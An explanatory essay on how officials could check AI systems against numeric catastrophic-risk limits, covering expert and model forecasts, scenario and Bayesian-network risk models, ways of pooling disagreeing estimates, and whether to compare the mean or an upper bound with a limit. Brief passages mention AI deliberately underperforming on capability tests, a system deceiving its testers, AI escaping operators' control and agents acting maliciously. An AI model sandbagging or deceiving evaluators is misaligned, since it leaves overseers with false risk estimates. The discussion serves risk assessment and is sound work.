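# Judging compliance with AI risk limits when estimates are deeply uncertain

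## Numeric risk limits and the spread of AI risk estimates

A numeric risk limit sets the highest permitted probability of a given harm. At a nuclear plant, for example, an engineer estimates the probability of an accident, and an official checks whether it is within the limit. Some governments and researchers want a similar check for the most capable AI systems, the general-purpose models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which might help someone build a biological weapon or escape their operators' control. European rules have moved some way towards this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers to estimate large-scale risks by "state of the art" methods, but that nobody has yet agreed what those methods are.

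Comparing an estimate with a numeric limit works when estimates broadly agree, and AI risk estimates do not. Suppose the limit for some disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, and two equally competent teams put the risk from a new model at 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500. The model meets the limit by the first estimate and exceeds it twentyfold by the second, so the verdict depends on how the official judging compliance treats the disagreement.

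### The parts of a limit

An official can apply a risk limit only if it specifies an event, a severity, a probability and a period. The running example here is an invented limit under which the probability that an AI system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people may be no higher than 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the tolerance limit, the highest probability that the regulator accepts for a harm of that severity over that period.

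The event that a risk limit covers can be hard to define. For the 2025 working paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. People would start such an epidemic, and the AI would only have helped. If helping counts as causing, the increase of 1.2 percentage points a year is 120 times the running example's limit, though it covers all LLMs together. If the limit covers only events that an AI causes by itself, the increase is irrelevant to it.

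Severity needs its own figure, because multiplying it by probability loses too much information. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent mishap. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of losing 1,000 lives works out to one expected death every ten years, which poorly describes the event the limit is meant to prevent. They instead draw a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. The curve can only fall or stay level as damage grows, so anyone who assigns a probability to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity must assign at least that probability to an AI-caused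 event that kills 1,000 people or more.

Kaplan and Garrick would probably still have objected to the running example. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept an option with its costs, benefits and risks together. A large risk can therefore be worth taking, and a small one can be intolerable if someone could remove it cheaply. Judging compliance against a fixed limit leaves out the benefits. Defenders of fixed limits can answer that a legislature weighs the benefits once, when it chooses the figure, and that a company is a bad judge of how its own product's benefits compare with strangers' lives.

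### Chance and ignorance

Nobody can tell how a fair coin will land, however much they know about it. If the coin may be bent, it is also uncertain how often it lands heads, though a few hundred tosses would remove most of that doubt. Kaplan and Garrick call the share of heads in a long run of tosses the "frequency", which is a fact about the world even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. They use "probability" to mean a person's degree of confidence.

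For a risk that people will run only once, Kaplan and Garrick imagine taking the same course of action many times and counting how often disaster follows. Since nobody knows that frequency, the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick call the "probability of frequency". The analyst can then report, for instance, 90% confidence that the frequency is no higher than a certain figure. Doubt about the frequency is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce.

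The distinction matters for a limit because the same number can reflect very different states of knowledge. Suppose two people assess the same AI system. The first is convinced that an event with at least 1,000 deaths has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year. The second is 90% confident that the frequency is 1 in a million a year but leaves a 10% chance that it is 1 in 2,000. The second assessor's weighted average is also about 1 in 20,000, so both would give an official the same single probability, which is half the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the official asks whether the system complies, however, the first can answer yes, while the second must report a 10% chance that the risk is five times the limit.

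The large figures that AI researchers quote in public have a similar problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crash.

Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same curve. Under deep uncertainty, they cannot be expected to agree. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables in those models, or the value of the possible outcomes. A risk limit settles much of the question of value in advance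 by naming the harm and its tolerable probability, but it leaves open which models and probabilities to use.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the clearest sign that AI risk belongs in this category. It describes an experiment in which two groups tried to talk through their disagreement. A concerned group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting events), put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of about 170. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. An official who consulted both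 groups would be left with both figures, even if, as Kaplan and Garrick could reply, specialists and generalists start from different evidence.

### What the current estimates cover

The most carefully specified recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probabilities from panels of people and, since September 2026, from a standing group of language models. The human experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event being forecast as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills, within a five-year period, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

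The language models' forecasts appear on a dashboard named AIRO, for Automated AI Risk Outlook. Four leading models each do their own web research and estimate the probability that AI will be the proximate cause of an event killing at least 10% of the world's population. AIRO reports the median of the four estimates, which is one of several ways to pool forecasts. The models run every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so the 10 September figures in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) may have changed since.

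Two often-quoted personal estimates come from people at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave an estimate of 25% at an Axios event a year earlier. The last column of the table spreads each probability evenly over its period, counting to the end of the year named.

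| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-caused; over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Same | By 2050 | 2% | 0.08% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | AI-caused; at least 10% of humanity killed | 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Same | By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.11% |
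| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Same | By 2050 | 6% (single models 1.5% to 7.5%) | 0.25% (0.06% to 0.32%) |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | AI's future going "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Not calculable |

Amodei's figure is the least usable of these. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he was answering a question about "p(doom)", which the article explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". Because this leaves no room for anything in between, it looks more like a rough division of the future into bad and good than an estimate of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute cited the figure as the chance of "human extinction" within "the next few decades", but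 the Axios article gives no time period.

Other public estimates range even more widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

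Some apparent contradictions between risk estimates shrink when the estimates cover similar events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study of 272 experts, reports that respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is far lower, but the 272 experts were considering outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial losses alone were enough to qualify. When the panel considered an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, with a 25% chance that the event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. A difference remains because the 272 experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks separately,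 but it is far smaller than the raw figures suggest.

Part of the remaining spread comes from not knowing how fast AI will improve. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median panel expert puts the probability of the great catastrophe by that year at 0.08%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate is 1%, about twelve times as high. An official has to decide before knowing which case will hold.

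### From a cumulative figure to a yearly one

Most forecasts cover several years, while the running example's limit applies to one year. If the probability over *T* years is *P*, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). For small probabilities this is very nearly *P* divided by *T*. AIRO's 0.47% covers 10 September 2026 to the end of 2030, about 4.3 years, and 0.47 divided by 4.3 gives 0.11% a year. The approximation is less accurate for large probabilities. A 25% risk over ten years is 2.8% a year, but dividing by ten gives 2.5%.

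Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time can mislead more than the arithmetic does. AIRO's estimate for the first twelve months is 0.01%, so nearly all of the 0.47% risk to 2030 falls in the following 3.3 years, at about 0.14% a year. The same subtraction for 2031 to 2050 gives nearly 0.3% a year. These rates are approximate because AIRO takes a separate median for each period. A regulator who looked only at the coming year would see a risk less than a tenth of the annual average to 2030.

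An average of 0.11% a year is eleven times the running example's limit, and for a far graver event. However, it covers all the world's AI, whereas the limit applies to one system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system under review carries a twentieth of the total risk. Its risk is then 0.005% a year by AIRO's average to 2030, which is half the limit, and more than 0.05% by Hubinger's figure, which is at least five times the limit. The four forecasts to 2050 from AIRO's members fall on both sides of the limit. The system passes at 0.003% a year using the lowest, from Claude Opus 5, but fails at 0.016% using the highest, from GPT-6 Astra. A failure is more certain than a pass because these estimates are for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, and the limit is for one that kills 1,000 people, which must be at least as probable and is surely more so. The assumed share also matters,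 since twenty systems, each exactly at its limit, would together carry a risk of 0.2% a year.

### Why no record settles the matter

An official could check a limit on car accidents by counting them. But no AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of these forecasts has happened, and a few years without one are weak evidence about events this rare. Kaplan and Garrick treat the absence of an event as evidence to be weighed with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new facts. Someone who thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million a year, and then sees four years without a disaster, should lower their probability for the higher frequency only from 50% to 49%. That frequency is a hundred times the limit in the running example.

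Nuclear engineers also had no long record of meltdowns. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split a meltdown into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them along a branching tree of events. This method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is impossible for leading AI systems, because the systems serve countless purposes in open-ended surroundings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers to put into them. There have been smaller incidents, and Scribner mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but using an incident such as a hacked website to estimate the risk of a thousand deaths requires a model of how harm grows,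 which is also disputed. It is also uncertain whether forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes.

People can put a number on a risk even when it is deeply uncertain. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Two insurers could still set very different prices if they had different scenarios in mind.

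## Combining conflicting estimates into one distribution

Before an official can compare a system's risk with a limit, someone has to combine the forecasts into one probability distribution, like Kaplan and Garrick's curve over possible frequencies. Analysts make choices when they build an estimate out of parts and when they pool the estimates of people who disagree, and some of these choices determine whether the system passes.

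### Building an estimate from scenarios

One of the two leading methods for AI comes from researchers at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes particular ways harm could happen and puts numbers on each part separately.

They begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a form of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, too many to model, so they drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those that have been common or that they expect AI to help most with.

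They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose 20 groups each try once every ten years to kill at least 1,000 people, and each attempt has four steps with a 10% chance each. That makes two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit in the running example.

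The team then uses historical rates and incident reports to set a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and a specialist checks each number. To test this checking, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

Nobody can observe how much a future AI will help an attacker, so the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. It asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to that AI would complete a given step. The experts do this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. For each, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss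 one another's answers and revise their own. In the invented case, if they concluded that AI raises the chance of completing each step from 10% to 15%, the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to about 1 in 1,000.

The team fits a curve to each expert's answers. For a probability, it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, it uses a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m*, a maximum *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the total risk. The results of all the runs form the combined distribution.

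Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert changes the result. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. If each run uses a single expert's values, the chance of both steps happening is 1% or 25%, which averages 13%. If the value for each step is drawn from either expert at random, the average is 9%, because the two 50% estimates are drawn together less often.

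### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. They compared three levels of AI help: none, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-contest puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

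Eliciting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine of them estimated one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the apparent drop came from their ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

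In the one scenario that both people and simulated experts estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the people's estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The people's distribution was also so lopsided that its mean lay above its 75th percentile, so an official who reported the mean would give a much higher risk than one who reported the median.

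The spread grew in almost every scenario as the AI improved. Among the human experts, disagreement about quantities increased with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if they knew one factor exactly, and found that all four factors mattered to a similar degree. A regulator therefore could not narrow the range much by paying for a single study, such as a count of ransomware groups.

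The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Its models estimate average yearly damage in dollars, but checking a limit like the one in the running example requires the probability that harm exceeds a certain size. The experts gave ranges around an average, which tend to leave out rare, enormous losses, and the nine scenarios cover only part of what attackers might do. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report the view that many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a system breaks a limit but not that it complies.

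### A network built around the threshold

The other leading method starts from the threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. One variable might be how autonomously an AI can act, with an arrow to how far an attack can spread. The last variable is the threshold, with states that could run from "Low" to "Intolerable". The network gives a probability for each state and recalculates these probabilities when new evidence arrives.

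A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI is highly autonomous. The chance that its risk is intolerable is 2% if it is highly autonomous and 0.1% if it is not. The overall chance of intolerable risk is then 0.67%, which rises to 2% if a test shows that the AI is highly autonomous. Analysts can also reason backwards. If they learned that the risk was intolerable, they would be about 90% sure that the AI was highly autonomous.

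Murray's team also calculates with a Bayesian network, so the two methods differ mainly in purpose. The SaferAI models produce a distribution of damage, which an official can compare with any limit. Jackson's network gives the probability that a particular line has been crossed, which is closer to what an official judging compliance wants to know. However, someone must first define "intolerable", which Jackson and colleagues call a question for society that cannot be answered with statistics. They offer a way to build such a network but do not propose a definitive threshold.

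The network has practical limits too. A variable's probability table can grow exponentially with the number of variables it depends on, so a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables may need 1,024 entries. A standard network also has no loops, which makes it awkward for modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Why dependence matters

The invented attack had four steps with a 10% chance each, and multiplying them gave 1 in 10,000. That is correct only if success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. If the same skill decides all four steps, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. When an attacker has alternative routes, wrongly assuming independence overstates the risk instead. With two routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 19% if they are independent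 but only 10% if they succeed or fail together.

AI abilities are probably correlated. As Jackson and colleagues point out, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Yet most current models assume that their parameters are independent, partly because of the work involved in estimating correlations. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five. Modelers must estimate each correlation from almost no data, and the added uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of including the correlations.

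Murray's team accounts for some of the dependence among its estimates by asking for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one, and by drawing each run from one expert. It leaves out other links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack if it works more often. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence. They recommend tools such as copulas, functions that join separate distributions without altering any of them. Murray's team considered copulas but left them out for simplicity. An official given a model that assumes independence can at least ask for a second run in which the steps' probabilities rise and fall together, to see whether the verdict changes.

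### Five experts and three verdicts

Suppose five experts each estimate the yearly risk from the same AI system: 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in 10,000, so three experts would pass the system and two would fail it. The official can pool the estimates by taking the median, the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) or the arithmetic mean. The last column of the table shows the results if the middle expert's estimate changes to 1 in 1,000.

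| Pooling rule | Pooled yearly risk | Compared with the limit | If the middle expert says 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes, at a tenth of the limit | 1 in 1,000: fails |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 in 100,000 | Passes, at a quarter of the limit | 6.3 in 100,000: passes |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2 in 1,000 | Fails, at 22 times the limit | 2.4 in 1,000: fails |

A single extreme estimate can't move the median far, whether it is a mistake or an attempt to sway the result. AIRO pools its forecasts by taking the median. But the median ignores how far away the outer estimates are. It would be the same if the two most worried experts had said 1 in 2. If a panel is split three to two, the median can also jump from one group's estimates to the other's when one person changes their mind.

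The geometric mean suits quantities that people misjudge by multiplicative factors. If one expert's estimate is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, the geometric mean gives the true value, while the arithmetic mean is about five times too high. The geometric mean also works well with odds, which are almost the same as probabilities when the probabilities are small. If all the experts receive the same new evidence and agree on its strength, pooling their odds this way gives the same result before or after they take the evidence into account. The arithmetic mean does not generally have this property. The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to very low estimates. If the expert with the lowest estimate says 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the pooled figure falls fourfold, though both estimates amount to "practically never". If that expert says zero,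 the pooled risk is zero whatever the other four think.

The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if the official believes that one of the five estimates is right but has no idea which. There is then a one in five chance that the risk is 1 in 100, which alone adds 2 in 1,000 to the mean. Murray's simulation pools estimates this way, because it picks each expert equally often. However, the highest estimate dominates the mean. On a panel of five, any one member who says more than 1 in 2,000 is enough to fail the system, so whoever picks the panel has great influence over the result.

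The choice of rule therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If they are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, their errors should partly cancel, and the median or geometric mean is reasonable. If they hold rival theories of how AI behaves, there is no reason to expect the truth to lie between their estimates. The dispute between the concerned and sceptical forecasters looks much more like a disagreement between theories. For a limit on catastrophic risk, this favours the arithmetic mean, provided each expert can show how they reached their figure.

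### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weighting gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Experts could instead weight their own estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample, with a larger sample for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert estimates 20% and is as confident as someone who has seen ten cases, the estimate counts as two successes in ten attempts. If thirty real attempts then produce three successes, the combined estimate is five in forty, or 12.5%.

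Confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if the experts knew their guesses were unusual. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The group average could be wrong, but the experts clearly varied a great deal in self-awareness.

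Roger Cooke's method, from the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, weights experts by their performance on a test instead of their confidence. The analyst includes "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. With twenty seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the two middle bands and one above the 95th. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Someone with six true values below their 5th percentile and six above their 95th would score about one in a million. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a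 cut-off, and takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a review of 33 studies that had used the method. The weighted pool beat equal weighting in 32 of them when judged on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Because that test favors the method, they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest. The weighted pool still won in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies accuracy by narrowness. However, it won because its ranges were much narrower, and it was statistically less accurate than the equal-weight pool on the held-back questions. That is a drawback for an official whose main worry is that the true risk lies above the stated range.

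The method is harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Seed questions can cover next quarter's ransomware attacks or an AI's score on a coming test, but they can't show whether an expert is right to put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1,000. Weights would also have to be extreme to change the verdict. In the five-expert example, giving the most worried expert a weight of just 1% adds 1 in 10,000 to the pooled risk, which equals the whole limit. Dropping that expert and weighting the other four equally still leaves a pooled risk two and a half times the limit.

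### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between experts adds reassurance only if they reached their views separately. Suppose two experts both start by putting the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and each then sees evidence that makes it ten times less likely. Both report about 1 in 1,000. If their evidence is independent, someone who had seen all of it would put the chance at about 1 in 10,000, right at the limit. If they had both read the same study, the chance would still be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. An official who sees only the two answers cannot tell whether the evidence was independent, and all three pooling rules give about 1 in 1,000 either way.

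Averaging experts' estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average gives as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size can match more than two. Discussion can make this worse because, although it spreads useful facts, it also brings the answers closer together without adding evidence from outside the group.

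The estimates of the five experts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated varied less than those of the nine people, and Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was real agreement or a lack of variety. The people expected a far larger increase in risk, so the narrow spread of the simulated estimates was not evidence that they were right. Using several language models helps only to the extent that their training data and habits of reasoning differ.

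Participants in the Jackson and colleagues workshop broadly favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging them, as climate scientists do. If the models agree, confidence goes up, although risk models can share errors too. If they diverge, the gap shows which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, but AI catastrophe models have no such record. The participants also noted that models with very different total risk estimates can still agree on which safeguard works best. That helps a company choose safeguards, but an official checking a limit needs the totals.

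Most of these models also depend on the same tests of what an AI can do. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to draw out an AI's full ability, or if the AI deliberately underperforms, every model that uses the results will underestimate the risk. They expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if analysts added it to the models.

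## Comparing the median, the mean or an upper bound with the limit

After pooling the forecasts, the official has one curve over the possible values of the yearly risk. The limit is a single number, so the official has to take a single number from the curve to compare with it.

Assessors can compare the limit with the median, the mean or an upper bound. The true risk is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mean weights every possible value by its probability. The upper bound is a high percentile, usually the 95th, in which case a system passes only if the assessors are at least 95% sure that its risk is below the limit. The choice among these figures is separate from the choice of pooling rule. For example, an official could average five experts' probability curves arithmetically and still compare the median of the result with the limit.

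### A lognormal example

Analysts of rare failures often describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. It suits estimates that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Two numbers define it, the median and the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

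σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

and the mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The table applies these formulas to the running example, where the median is 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is 10 in 100,000 on the table's scale.

| Error factor | Median (per 100,000) | Mean (per 100,000) | 95th percentile (per 100,000) | Chance that the risk exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.03% |
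| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 21% |
| 224 | 1 | 224 | 224 | 24% |

With an error factor of 10, the median and the mean are both below the limit, and the 95th percentile equals it. The mean reaches the limit at an error factor of about 34. With an error factor of 100, the median is still a tenth of the limit, but the mean is five times the limit and the 95th percentile is ten times the limit. The chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is then about one in five.

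An error factor of 100 is not extreme for AI. It means 90% confidence that the yearly risk lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, and the five invented experts' estimates covered an even wider range.

If the uncertainty is wide enough, comparing the mean with the limit is stricter than comparing the 95th percentile, even though people tend to think of an upper bound as the cautious choice. For a lognormal distribution, the two are equal when σ²/2 = 1.645σ, which gives σ = 3.29 and an error factor of about 224. At larger values of σ, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.

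A lognormal curve has no upper end, but a probability cannot exceed 1. At an error factor of 224, about 42% of the mean in the table comes from impossible values above 1. Counting those values as 1 lowers the mean from 224 to about 154 in 100,000. At an error factor of 100, the same correction lowers the mean by only 6%, so the verdict there doesn't change. With the table's median, the corrected mean stays below the 95th percentile at every error factor. With a much lower median, such as 1 in 10 million, the mean can still exceed the 95th percentile after the correction.

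### The case for the mean

Suppose an official approves 100 AI systems, each with a median annual risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 100. The medians imply one disaster in a thousand years, while the means imply about one every twenty years. If the probability distributions accurately represent the uncertainty, the figure based on the means is the right expectation, whether the errors in the 100 estimates are independent or all run in the same direction. Someone who must decide alone, and who cares about how many people die, should therefore act on the mean, since deaths are equally bad whether they come from a well-understood risk or a poorly understood one.

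The argument is weaker if the official can wait. If two systems have the same mean risk, but one estimate is firm and the other very uncertain, more research could change the decision only for the uncertain one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the mean. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets numeric guidelines that plant owners compare with mean estimates of risk when they want to change the terms of their licences, for instance to test some valves less often. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage. The NRC does not normally consider an increase of more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. It considers an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000. For smaller increases, the owner need not calculate the total. The figures for a large early release of radioactivity are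 ten times lower.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons for comparing the mean from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission intended its safety goals to be compared with means, so using another figure would change what the goals require. Unlike the median, the mean also reflects how wide the distribution is. In typical reactor studies the mean fell at about the 70th to 80th percentile, so it was already somewhat cautious.

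That last reason depends on how uncertain reactor risk estimates are. In a lognormal distribution, a mean at the 70th to 80th percentile implies an error factor of roughly 6 to 16. With an error factor of 100, the mean is at the 92nd percentile. So the estimates for which the NRC adopted the mean were much less uncertain than those for AI catastrophes.

Calculating a true mean also takes care. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two identical valves, each with an average failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives a 2.3 in a million chance that both fail. But engineers estimated both figures from the same data, so if one is too low, so is the other. The right answer is the square of the average plus the variance, or 6 in a million, which is 2.7 times higher. An analyst can make the same mistake with the steps of an AI-assisted attack, because multiplying the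 best guesses for each step does not give the mean.

The NRC considers means adequate for uncertainty about parameters, such as how often a pump fails. If experts disagree about the model itself, the plant's owner must also show that a reasonable alternative would not significantly change the assessment. An alternative counts as reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the owner's assumption. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how to model the risk. An official who followed the NRC's practice would therefore check compliance under each serious theory of how AI could cause a disaster, instead of relying only on a mean across the theories.

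The NRC treats its guidelines as approximate and may approve a change slightly above them. But owners who approve changes themselves cannot count a result above the guideline as meeting it. This distinction matters for AI companies because they largely assess their own systems.

### How one remote story can set the mean

A small part of the probability distribution can determine the mean. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's risk is negligible, but assigns a 1% chance to a scenario in which the system has deceived its testers and the yearly risk is 1 in 10. That scenario adds 1 in 1,000 to the mean, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The system can pass only if the assessor puts the chance of the scenario below 0.1%, and nobody has a record of past cases that could distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

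The concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree in this way, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. An official who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right gets a mean of 2.1%, and the concerned group's estimate accounts for 2.0 of those percentage points.

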